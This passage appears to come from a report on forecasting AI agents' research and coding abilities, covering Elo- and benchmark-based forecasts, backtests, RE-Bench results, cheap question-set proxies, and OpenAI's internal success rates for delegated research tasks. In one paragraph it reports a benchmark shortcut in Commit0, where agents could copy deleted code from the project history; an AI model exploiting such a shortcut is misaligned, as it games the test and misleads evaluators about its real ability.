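The study tried two general scores. One was the first principal component of a set of static benchmarks, computed with Ruan and colleagues' method. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The ratings work as in chess, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons. Almost every public model has a rating, and ratings have no ceiling, whereas the principal component stops rising once models solve all the benchmarks behind it. But a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool. The R-squared between the two scores was 0.74, so they overlap a good deal but are not interchangeable.

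In an invented example, the best model's Elo rises by 80 points a year, and the target score is σ(0.02 × (Elo − 1350)).

| January | Best Elo | Log-odds of the target score | Predicted target score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1250 | −2.0 | 12 |
| 2025 | 1330 | −0.4 | 40 |
| 2026 | 1410 | 1.2 | 77 |
| 2027 | 1490 | 2.8 | 94 |

Substituting the straight line into the S-shaped curve gives σ(*ec* × date + *ed* + *f*), which has the same form as a curve fitted directly from date to target. Using a general score as an intermediate step therefore adds no flexibility, but it lets the forecast draw on more data. When Pimpale and colleagues made their forecast, only eight models had RE-Bench scores and far more had Elo ratings, so they could estimate the pace of general progress from the larger group and use the eight only to link general ability to RE-Bench.

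### The backtest used static targets

A backtest applies a forecasting method to the past, where the answers are known. Pimpale and colleagues divided 38 models with Elo ratings from a public leaderboard into four groups of about equal size by release date. They fitted the method on the oldest group to predict the second, then on the two oldest to predict the third, and then on the three oldest to predict the fourth.

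The first test used only the S-shaped curve and each model's actual general score. The root mean squared error was 0.068 with the principal component and 0.080 with Elo, or about 7 and 8 percentage points. It was 0.102 with training compute in place of a general score, and 0.146 with release date. To avoid circularity, the principal component used to predict each benchmark excluded that benchmark.

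They then tested the whole path from the starting point to the target, this time counting errors only on frontier models.

| General score in between | Error starting from training compute | Error starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Both two-step routes gave better forecasts from release date than from compute, perhaps because release date reflects improvements in training methods as well as larger training runs. Going through Elo improved forecasts from release date but made forecasts from compute much worse. Some of these differences may be noise, since each group has so few frontier models.

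All six targets in the backtest were static: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, hard mathematics problems, instruction following and multistep reasoning puzzles. The backtest is therefore good evidence that a date and a general score can predict other question-and-answer tests, but it gives no evidence about agents. Some test periods were also only two months long, while the forecasts for agents looked 11 months ahead.

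### The forecasts for agents

Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for the agentic forecasts because many leading models lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate the principal component, which had a lower error in the backtest. The researchers ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test, and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. Their scaffold was deliberately simple, with two command shells, a file editor, and a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run. For RE-Bench, they used METR's scores and let the curve level off at 1.67 instead of 1, because 1.67 was the average of the highest scores that the benchmark's creators thought possible.

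The low-elicitation forecasts use results from the simple scaffold, except on RE-Bench, where they use METR's runs. The high-elicitation forecasts also use the best results from public leaderboards. The last two columns are for a score of 90%, or 1.0 on RE-Bench.

| Target | Elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Date of high score | 95% interval for that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Little | 54% | January 2028 | – |
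| SWE-bench Verified | Much | 87% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | Little | 55% | June 2027 | – |
| Cybench | Much | 66% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | Little | 0.73 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The interval for RE-Bench covers almost eight years because eight models are too few to show the shape of a curve. Almost any plausible outcome would fall inside it, so a safety team could not have used it to plan, although the early end was a fair warning that a score of 1.0 might come within months.

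### SWE-bench Verified came out between the two forecasts

Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page gives SWE-bench Verified scores of 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, and 79% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 76% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both released in February 2026. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, Epoch AI used a standard method for all models on this benchmark, so these scores don't come from scaffolds that developers tuned to their own models. The forecast of 54% for lightly prepared agents was about 20 points too low, more than twice the typical error in the backtest. A more generous scaffold may explain part of the gap, since Pimpale and colleagues capped their runs tightly.

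The forecast of 87% looks too high, since the best score on Epoch AI's page from any model up to late 2026 is 83%. But the forecast was for the best public combination of model and scaffold, and Epoch AI doesn't search for the best scaffold. The curve also assumed that a perfect agent would score 100%. If some of the problems have faulty tests, as some CORE-Bench tasks did, scores will level off below 100% and the curve will overestimate them near the top.

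The Cybench forecasts are harder to judge, because developers often use their own cybersecurity challenges. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two such sets. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older set, where a challenge counts as solved if any of up to 200 attempts succeeds. It solved none of the 13 in the newer set, which simulates whole attacks. Neither result can be compared with a forecast of 55% or 66% on Cybench.

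### RE-Bench passed 1.0 early, on a more generous count

Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, averaged 1.04 on RE-Bench. At face value, that score is above the level that Pimpale and colleagues expected around December 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think, a mode that allows more reasoning.

Their two RE-Bench figures also imply rough dates for higher scores. On a curve that levels off at 1.67, the log-odds are

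ln(score / (1.67 − score)),

or −0.25 for a score of 0.73 and 0.40 for a score of 1.0. The curve therefore rises by 0.65 in the 11 months to December 2026. A score of 1.27 has log-odds of 1.16, so the curve would get there after roughly another 13 months, in January 2028 (calculated here). Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it almost two years before that.

But Google DeepMind measured something easier than a typical single run. It used METR's scaffold with few changes and left out the two tasks that need internet access. On the other five, it gave the agent 16 attempts of two hours each and counted the best one. (The exception was the task of predicting how best to train a larger model. There the agent can't see its own score and so couldn't pick its best attempt, and Google DeepMind used the average.)

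Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page summarises METR's own runs as passes and failures, and Gemini 3 Pro passed only 35%. If each attempt independently had a 35% chance of passing, the chance of at least one pass in 16 would be 1 − 0.65¹⁶, or 99.9%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the gain from 16 attempts would be smaller, but a model that usually fails can still look very strong when only its best attempt counts.

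A high score on a single task can also raise the average. One task is to speed up a program that trains a language model. Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. Google DeepMind describes this as double the reference score. If that means a score of 2, the average score on the other four tasks was about 1.09 (calculated here).

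The forecast of 0.73 was for lightly prepared agents, and no published result repeats that measurement exactly. However, METR's pass rates suggest that the forecast was too low by early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97% of its runs, up from 62% for Claude Opus 4.5, released about ten weeks earlier. A pass rate can't be converted into a normalised score without the individual results, but a model that passed nearly every run is unlikely to have averaged under 0.73.

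A more exact test of these forecasts may never come, because public normalised scores on RE-Bench seem to stop with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The headings of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) do not mention the benchmark. They describe a "holistic assessment" of machine learning research, which found that AI has not significantly accelerated the whole process and that some parts are becoming automated while people remain involved. Such an assessment may be more informative than a saturated benchmark, but it has no score to forecast. Without new results, nobody can check whether a lightly prepared agent averages 1.0 by December 2026, or whether scores level off at 1.67. A forecaster who switches to a harder benchmark has to start again with results from few models.

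Both Gemini models scored above 1.0, the level chosen as the one to watch, yet Google DeepMind judged them to be below its alert threshold for machine learning research. A forecast meant to warn a safety team has to predict when models will reach the team's own threshold, which could be much later than when they reach 1.0.

### The same general score can hide very different agents

The two-step method bases its forecasts of research scores on a single general score. But in early 2026, three models with similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index had very different pass rates on RE-Bench.

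| Model | Released | ECI | RE-Bench runs passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 157 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 156 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153 | 35 |

A forecaster who knew all three ECI scores would have expected GPT-5.2 to do best. The RE-Bench rates come from only seven tasks, and METR may not have used the same scaffold for all three models, but a gap of 62 points is too large for luck alone to explain. The gap also fits the pattern of Claude models doing better on agentic tasks than expected from their general scores. Epoch AI lists another case on MirrorCode, a software engineering benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33% and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the same ECI, scored 9%.

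This scatter makes forecasts of the frontier too low. The S-shaped curve gives the average target score for models with a given general score, but the frontier is the best score, and several developers usually have models of similar general ability. Suppose five such models score around the curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the five will be about 12 points above the curve on average, even if the curve and the forecast of the general score are exactly right. Fitting the top of the range, as Zhang and colleagues did with their 98th percentile, would reduce this error, but it requires far more than eight models.

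### Elicitation matters more than the choice of method

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use the same model. The resulting forecasts are 33 points apart for January 2026 and 22 months apart for the date of a 90% score. In the backtest, the errors of the six forecasting methods differed by only about 12 points at most. Someone commissioning a forecast should therefore decide which scaffold and budget it should assume before debating which general score to use.

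A curve fitted to leaderboard results also combines progress in models with progress in scaffolds, so extrapolating it assumes that both will continue as before. On Cybench, the forecasts for the two levels of elicitation were only 11 points apart. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because few people had tried hard to improve agents for that benchmark by early 2025. If so, the gap is weak evidence of how much scaffolds could raise scores.

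### Reasoning time was missing from the fit

When Pimpale and colleagues made their forecasts, most gains had come from larger and better training runs. OpenAI's o1, which learned to reason at length before answering, was only a few months old. Apollo Research's summary of the study, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), says that only one data point for well-prepared agents used o1, and that some of the researchers thought the forecasts were too conservative for this reason.

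The effect can be large. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, describe a pattern in recent evaluations of agents, where the average success rate rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens an agent may use in one run:

success rate = *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens).

Their full evaluation allows 50 million tokens per run, 25 times as many as Pimpale and colleagues allowed, or about 4.6 doublings. If each doubling added 3 percentage points, a figure invented for illustration, the same model would score about 14 points higher with the larger budget. A forecast could therefore miss by a wide margin even if it were right about the model itself.

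Jorgensen and colleagues found that extending a single run scales differently from making several separate attempts, so the simple formula for repeated attempts can't describe the gain from letting one run continue. They also found that new models solve some tasks that older ones could not, and that it is hard to predict which, which limits any forecast based on older models. Once a new model exists, however, a rough check takes little compute. Twenty runs of at most 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations apart, while the full evaluation takes five runs on each of 107 tasks.

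Reasoning may also have weakened the link between Elo and agentic scores. People on Chatbot Arena mostly judge answers to single prompts or short conversations. Training that helps a model recover from errors over hundreds of steps could raise its RE-Bench score a lot but barely change how much people like its answers. A curve fitted to earlier models would then underestimate later models' RE-Bench scores, even if it used their actual Elo ratings.

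### The pace changed

Fitting a straight line to general scores over time also assumes steady progress. METR originally found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every seven months since 2019, and that it might have doubled every four months in 2024. A line fitted in February 2025 to models from both periods would rise too slowly if the faster pace continued.

In the invented example, the target reaches 90% in August 2026 if Elo keeps rising by 80 points a year. If the rise speeds up to 120 points a year from January 2025, it does so in January 2026, almost seven months earlier. A forecast that assumed 80 points a year would give 77% for January 2026, while the actual score would be 88%.

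In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If 5 points still corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon, as at the ECI's launch, that rate would mean a doubling about every four months. On November 11, Epoch AI's newsletter reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra, which had appeared about two months before. At the earlier rate, the best score would have risen by a little over 2 points in that time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record within days.

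One jump of 5 points isn't much evidence of a lasting change, because the 90% interval for a single model can be 5 points wide. Two developers reaching the same level makes a fluke less likely. A longer comparison points the same way but less dramatically. Epoch AI now gives 157 to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and 173 to the best model so far. If that model came out in November, the index rose by 16 points in 11 months, or about 17 a year. (The best score is a point lower than in the newsletter, probably because Epoch AI refits all the scores together as results come in.)

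In a research forecast, the difference between 14 and 17 points a year is small over a few months, but after two years it grows to 6 points, which is more than one doubling of the time horizon on the launch conversion. Forecasters can reduce this error by refitting the line with every new frontier model and by publishing a second forecast based only on the last year's pace.

### How far one trend carries over to other work

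Even a correct forecast of general progress has to be translated into a particular kind of work. In July 2025, METR compared progress on nine existing benchmarks by converting the scores on each into time horizons. It assumed that an agent's chance of completing a task is

σ(β × log₂(horizon / task length)),

with an adjustment for guessing on multiple-choice tests. On METR's own tasks, β averages about 0.6, so an agent with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance on a one-hour task, 35% on a two-hour task and 23% on a four-hour task. If a benchmark published only an overall score, METR looked for the horizon at which the average predicted success matched that score. This turns even a GPQA result into a number of minutes, although the estimate can be far off when the horizon is much longer or shorter than the benchmark's typical task.

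| Kind of task | Time horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop software | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving cars (Tesla) | Measured separately | Doubling about every 20 months |

The horizons are now long out of date, but comparing them across domains still helps in choosing a predictor. Horizons on GPQA and on METR's software and research tasks were similar in length and grew at similar rates, so progress on science questions would have predicted progress on research engineering fairly well. As models approached the maximum score on GPQA, though, the time people needed for a question stopped predicting whether the best models would answer it correctly, so forecasters can't use a saturated GPQA to extend the trend.

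Two domains can improve at the same rate while one stays far behind, as computer use does. A time horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or almost two years at four months per doubling. A forecaster could correct for a constant lag after seeing a few scores from the lagging domain. Some of the lag may also be easy to remove, since inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined in OSWorld, a test of computer use.

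A constant correction wouldn't work for self-driving because the gap between the horizons widens. In two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows only 2.3-fold. METR's results are noisy, and they mostly cover domains where AI already does well and tests are easy to score, so METR can't tell whether other skills with short horizons will catch up or stagnate. It notes that the date when AI can automate AI research depends on the last skills to be automated. A forecast based on GPQA or RE-Bench could therefore be right about research engineering but years too early for whole research projects.

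## Building a proxy from selected test items

A static benchmark score averages over hundreds or thousands of questions, many of which are too easy or too hard to separate current models. A forecaster could pick the questions that best predict an expensive evaluation and give a new model only those. In July 2026, Song and colleagues built such proxies, with 100 questions each, for four agentic tests. The proxies predicted the scores of left-out models with an average error of 3.8 points. But none of the four tests is a research evaluation, and on one the proxy may be only slightly more accurate than guessing the average score.

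### How PACE picks its questions

The method starts from a table of 14 models' results on 44,238 questions from 19 static benchmarks. These cover knowledge, mathematics, coding, planning, instruction following, function calling and image understanding. The four targets are SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal (bugs reported with screenshots and other images), SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose a bug) and GAIA. The target scores come from the OpenHands Index, a leaderboard that runs every model in the same scaffold.

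Song and colleagues give each question two ratings. Relevance is the rank correlation between the models' scores on that question and their scores on the target, ignoring the sign. Leverage comes from a singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis, which splits the table of results *X* into a few main patterns:

*X* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, and leverage of question *i* = sum of *V*ᵢ² over the patterns kept.

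Here *V*ᵢ is the weight of question *i* in a pattern. A question with high leverage contributes a lot to the main differences between models, whether or not those differences matter for the target.

The proxy has two sets of questions, those with the highest relevance and those with the highest product of relevance and leverage. A separate regression for each set predicts a model's target score from its answers, and the forecast is a weighted average of the two predictions. Another regression uses the differences between two models' answers to predict which will score higher.

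For the leave-one-out test, the researchers reselected the questions for each left-out model, using only the other 13 models' results. The test matters because a method fitted to so many questions and so few models can match the known scores perfectly and still predict badly. Lasso, a common regression method that sets most weights to zero, had an average error of 0.5 points on the models used to fit it and 5.7 points on left-out models. Its rank correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.46. PACE's error rose much less, from 2.9 to 3.8 points.

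### What the proxies cost and how well they predict

The last two columns below are calculated from the published prices per question for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the number of questions from each benchmark.

| Target | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order (%) | Cost of proxy | Cost of full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83 | $0.93 | $63 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79 | $1.20 | $595 |
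| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85 | $3.00 | $193 |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90 | $0.78 | $421 |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84 | $1.50 | $318 |

The 100-question proxy for SWE-bench Verified costs about $1.20, roughly as much as having the agent fix a single bug. The 34 questions about web pages, at 0.7 cents each, and the 29 visual puzzles, at 1.8 cents each, cost 76 cents together, and the other 37 questions cost a little over 40 cents. Across the four targets, the proxies cost about 0.5% as much as the full tests. The share is about 1.5% for GAIA and SWE-bench Multimodal, partly because the SWE-bench Multimodal proxy includes 18 questions on long documents at 12 cents each.

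Another way to save money is to run a random sample of the target's own tasks. Song and colleagues found that matching PACE's accuracy this way costs roughly 100 times as much. A rough calculation supports this. If a model solves 73% of SWE-bench Verified, getting the average error down to 2.1 points requires running about 180 of the 500 tasks, which costs $214. But sampling has the important advantage that its error doesn't depend on whether the new model resembles older ones.

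These figures leave out the cost of building the proxies. At Sonnet 4.5's prices, running one model through all 19 static benchmarks would cost up to about $890, and the four agentic tests would cost another $1,270. The total for 14 models would be about $30,000, which the savings would cover after about 24 new models. If the agentic scores already exist, as they did here, the savings would cover the remaining cost after about ten. A developer that tests dozens of half-trained models would recover the cost quickly, but a customer choosing among five would not.

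### Does PACE beat guessing the average?

PACE's error of 2.1 points means little if the models' scores hardly differ. OpenHands describes only a small gap on SWE-bench Verified between Claude Opus 4.5 and several rivals, including GPT-5.2 Codex and DeepSeek V3.2. In February 2026, the software developer Simon Willison reproduced another set of SWE-bench Verified results, in which seven of PACE's 14 models scored from 71.4% to 76.8%. Using the average of the other six to predict each model's score gives an error of 2.1 points (calculated here), the same as PACE's. However, those runs did not use the OpenHands scaffold, and the seven models are probably among the strongest of the 14, so scores in the full group are likely to vary more.

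The Lasso results allow a second estimate of how PACE compares with guessing the average. Song and colleagues tried Lasso with five penalty strengths. The strongest probably set nearly every weight to zero, so that it predicted little more than the average score of the other models. Its error was 7.5 points across the four targets, about twice PACE's. On SWE-bench Verified, Lasso's error was at least 2.8 points at every penalty strength, so if the strongest penalty does amount to guessing the average, PACE improves on that guess by at least 0.7 points.

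PACE seems to extract useful information overall, but its error on SWE-bench Verified is low in large part because the models have similar scores. PACE also ranks models fairly well, which guessing the average can't do, though its correlation of 0.67 on this target is uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.89. A single general score, such as the ECI, would be a stronger baseline than the average, and it doesn't require selecting questions.

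The ranking on SWE-bench Verified also depended heavily on one technical step. Because target scores are noisy, Song and colleagues made 300 resampled versions of each and fitted the regression to all of them. Without this step, the rank correlation was 0.39 instead of 0.67. The size of the change is surprising, because for *B* versions *y*ᵦ with average *ȳ* and a prediction *ŷ*,

sum of (*ŷ* − *y*ᵦ)² = *B*(*ŷ* − *ȳ*)² + a constant.

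Fitting to 300 noisy versions of a score therefore gives almost the same result as fitting to the original score. But the errors now count 300 times, while the penalty that keeps the weights small still counts once, so the penalty has less effect. The improvement may come from this weaker penalty. If so, the order of closely matched models depends on the penalty's strength, which 14 models are too few to determine precisely.

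### Choosing from 44,238 questions with 13 models

Thirteen models can answer a question in only 2¹³, or 8,192, patterns of right and wrong. If every answer were a coin flip, each pattern would turn up about five times among 44,238 questions. In 24 of the patterns, the models that answer correctly all rank above the others in the target ranking, or all rank below them. So about 130 questions would separate strong agents from weak ones perfectly by chance, more than the 100 that PACE needs. Real answers aren't coin flips, but a single question's correlation with the target across 13 models is still weak evidence that it measures anything relevant.

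General ability probably explains much of the proxies' results on left-out models. Luck in choosing the questions can't explain those results, since the left-out models played no part in the choice. Proxies with 25 questions had an average rank correlation of 0.83, slightly better than the 0.81 with 100, as expected if most of the chosen questions measure the same thing. Proxies with 400 questions had the lowest average error, 3.3 points.

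The choice of questions also suggests that the proxies don't test the target skills directly. SWE-bench Verified involves only text, but 65 of the 100 questions in its proxy require images and only seven involve code. The proxy for SWT-Bench, a benchmark for writing software tests, has no coding questions (both counts are calculated from the published breakdowns). Song and colleagues explain that most of the 14 models already handle the coding questions, so visual questions distinguish between them better.

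The visual questions may also partly measure whether a model can process images. Some of the 14 models, such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder, are text-only. If they failed the visual questions for that reason and were also weaker at fixing bugs, the questions would look highly relevant to bug fixing. The proxy would then underestimate a new text-only model that was excellent at coding, and it would raise its forecast for a model whose developer had merely added image input.

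Song and colleagues recognise several of these problems. They treat the weights as reliable only in aggregate. They expect larger errors for models with a new architecture or kind of training, so they recommend refreshing the set of calibration models regularly. A proxy built from the 19 benchmarks cannot capture a skill that none of them measures. Developers could train on a fixed public set of 100 questions, so the researchers suggest changing the set often, keeping it private, or drawing a new subset for each evaluation. They have tested the method only in the OpenHands scaffold.

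### Starting a base model in the middle of a task

A single question can't show how a model behaves 50 steps into a job. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this by placing a model near the end of a task that another agent has already solved. They want to predict how good a coding agent a base model will become after post-training. Running the base models as agents doesn't predict this, because five of the six they tried on SWE-bench Verified solved nothing, including those whose post-trained versions score about 80%.

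The researchers collected successful runs by strong agents and replayed them, using the task's own tests to find the first edit after which the code passes. They call this the decisive step. The base model sees everything that came before it, and then faces one of three tests:

1. How much probability does the model give to the edit that worked?
2. Can it pick that edit from four options, when the tests have rejected the other three?
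3. If it continues the run itself up to 32 times, does at least one attempt pass?

The score for the first test is measured in bits per byte,

−(sum of log₂ of each token's probability) / (length of the edit in bytes),

and lower is better. At 0.10 bits per byte, a model gives a 100-byte edit a probability of about 1 in 1,000. At 0.15, the probability is about 1 in 33,000.

Yu and colleagues compared ten base models with their finished versions. The table shows rank correlations for two ordinary coding benchmarks and for tests built from DeepSWE, a separate set of coding tasks.

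| Test of the base model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the decisive edit | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Choosing the decisive edit | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Continuing the run (32 attempts) | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| RepoBench (completing code in a larger project) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | −0.39 | −0.57 |

Terminal-Bench tests command-line work, so it is the more demanding check on whether the predictions carry over to other tasks. Across the ten finished models, scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench have a rank correlation of 0.83 (calculated here). Letting the base models continue a run therefore predicted Terminal-Bench scores better than the finished models' SWE-bench Verified scores did.

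The task is easier with these ten models than with PACE's 14 because the finished versions of the ten range from 39% to 81% on SWE-bench Verified and from 7% to 79% on Terminal-Bench, so a rough measure can get most of the order right. Yu and colleagues give no confidence intervals and describe the correlations as indicative. They also gave three of the base models identical further training, and the tests correctly predicted the order of the results, which would happen by chance one time in six.

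They audited 1,682 questions from APTBench, the earlier set of questions for base models, and judged 43% of them faulty. APTBench's average software engineering score still had a rank correlation of 0.88 with SWE-bench Verified, so a test can rank models well even if many of its answers are wrong.

### Separating the model from its scaffold

Neither method can predict what happens when a model moves to a different scaffold. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, give the model and the scaffold separate abilities and predict single tasks instead of overall scores:

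P(success) = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty).

Suppose a model has an ability of 1.0, its scaffold has an ability of 0.5, and the task has a difficulty of 1.2. Adding the two abilities and subtracting the difficulty gives 0.3, which corresponds to a 57% chance of success. If the scaffold's ability were −0.5 instead, the chance would fall to 33%. For a task that no agent has tried, a second regression estimates the difficulty from the task description, the reference solution, the tests and the surrounding code.

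The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The last column shows the AUC of the same kind of model fitted to all the results, including the ones it predicts.

| What the method had not seen | Simple average | Best prediction | Fitted to all results |
|---|---|---|---|
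| Tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Pairings of model and scaffold on SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| All of SWE-bench Pro (harder bug fixing) | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| All of GSO (making programs faster) | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

Predictions for new pairings of models and scaffolds were nearly as good as the fit to all the results, but predictions for entirely new benchmarks were much weaker. The method can't handle an entirely new model or scaffold. A new model must first run in at least one known scaffold, so the method can reduce agentic testing but can't replace it with static questions.

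It also assumes that a better scaffold helps every model equally on the log-odds scale, so models would rank in the same order in every scaffold. On CORE-Bench Hard, however, moving from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.5's log-odds of success by 1.6 and lowered Claude Opus 4.1's by 0.4, so no single pair of scaffold abilities can fit both. Ge and colleagues warn that the assumption may fail as developers train models for particular scaffolds, which may already have happened with Claude Code.

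Their work on choosing tasks could still help with expensive evaluations. A task is most informative when the agent has about an even chance of solving it, because its information is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. For 30 held-out pairings of model and scaffold, an estimate based only on the model and scaffold was as accurate as one from running about ten random tasks. Choosing the most informative tasks kept this method's estimates more accurate than random choice at first, but the advantage was gone by about 40 tasks.

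### What a proxy for research evaluations would need

None of the three studies tries to predict scores on a research evaluation. GSO is the closest target, since RE-Bench also includes a task on making programs faster. Researchers could build a similar proxy for machine learning research, but the evaluations that would be most useful to predict are too expensive to run on many models.

Calibrating a proxy first requires enough models. If the observed rank correlation is 0.8, about 28 models are needed to put the lower end of the 95% interval at 0.6. At the prices reported for single strong models, running PaperBench once on all 28 would cost about $260,000, and running PostTrainBench three times on each would cost about $125,000. Three runs per model of CORE-Bench Hard in CORE-Agent would cost around $14,000, but strong agents already solve nearly all of the corrected version. A sensible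 compromise would be to calibrate on a few well-chosen tasks from a harder evaluation, using a wide range of models, including weak ones.

All of the models should use the same version of the same scaffold, with the same time limit and reasoning setting. Even a standardised leaderboard can mix software versions. For example, the June 2026 snapshot of the OpenHands Index on Hugging Face combines results from versions 1.8.3 to 1.18.1. A customer who wants forecasts for two scaffolds needs target scores from both.

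Models should be run more than once so that luck and technical faults don't distort the calibration. In the study by Yu and colleagues, one model scored zero when the server was overloaded and 35% when they ran it again. In a proxy built from 14 models, one such error could change which questions seem relevant. Researchers should also publish the results for each task so that others can resample them and estimate the noise. Ge and colleagues note that these data are not available for MLE-bench, PaperBench or RE-Bench.

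Before fitting a proxy, its builders also have to check the target for shortcuts. In Commit0, another task set in the OpenHands Index, agents have to rebuild deleted code, but the original code was still in the project's history. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) reports that removing this shortcut lowered MiniMax M2.5's score from 50% to 19% and four other models' scores by about 12 points each. PACE did not use Commit0, but a proxy fitted to the old Commit0 scores would have partly predicted which models copied the answer.

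The pool of questions should include situations from real research runs, such as a training log with a hidden fault or a half-finished experiment with three hours left. Questions taken from the middle of a run might measure some of the persistence and error recovery that general benchmarks miss. But the decisive step is harder to find in a research run than in a bug fix. Finding it among 100 code changes takes about seven checks if each check halves the range. For a bug fix, each check is a quick set of tests, but in PostTrainBench it could mean training a model again for several hours. Many research tasks also have no pass mark, so someone would have to choose a threshold, such as a medal in MLE-bench.

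Most importantly, a proxy needs to be tested on models newer than those used to build it. The builders would fix the questions and the formula, publish forecasts for models as they come out, and only then run the full evaluation. They would compare the proxy's errors with those from guessing the average, predicting from release date, and predicting from a general index such as the ECI. Researchers could already test PACE this way on its original targets. Its newest calibration models date from February 2026, and the snapshot on Hugging Face includes seven models released from March to May. The best of these, Claude Opus 4.8, averages 72% across the index's five task sets, five points above Opus 4.6, the strongest model used to build the proxies.

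## Real research work, and when a cheap score is enough

A proxy that perfectly predicted a research evaluation would be of little use if the evaluation didn't reflect research inside AI companies. Until 2026, outsiders had almost no data on this. Since then, OpenAI has published success rates for the agents its researchers use, and METR has spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal records. Agents are quickly getting better at real research work, as the benchmarks suggest, but their success rate varies so much by type of task that no single score could predict it.

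### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates from it.

| Tasks that researchers delegated | Period in 2026 | Completed without human help (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March | 23 |
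| Two to four hours of human work | October | 46 |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March | 13 |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October | 35 |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79 |
| Writing code to run and serve models | August 1 to October 18 | 25 |

These tasks had no answer key. A September report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), explains how the company estimated success at that point. An AI agent reviewed the researchers' sessions and classified each outcome. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed and 40 clearly fail, this method gives a success rate of 50%, although the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The November comparison uses an updated method.

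A larger problem is that researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks, and researchers delegate nothing else. If monitoring grows from 10% of the tasks to 40%, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%, even though the agents haven't improved. The success rate can also understate improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work. OpenAI cautioned that changes in the tasks researchers delegate could have affected its figures.

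Researchers also help agents during tasks. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Research evaluations normally don't allow this help, so they may underestimate what a researcher and an agent can do together.

A general score can't reproduce the spread between 79% and 25%, because a model has the same score whichever job it is doing. On the log-odds scale, the two rates are 2.4 units apart. From March to October, success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose by about 1.0 unit and success on four-to-eight-hour tasks by about 1.3. At the slower of those rates, the gap between monitoring runs and writing serving code equals about 16 months of progress. (Part of it may simply reflect longer serving tasks.)

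The two length groups improved by similar amounts, so a general score might have tracked the rise fairly well. To predict the success rate for a particular kind of work, a forecaster also needs results from real tasks to learn how hard that work is for agents.

### Passing a test and doing useful work

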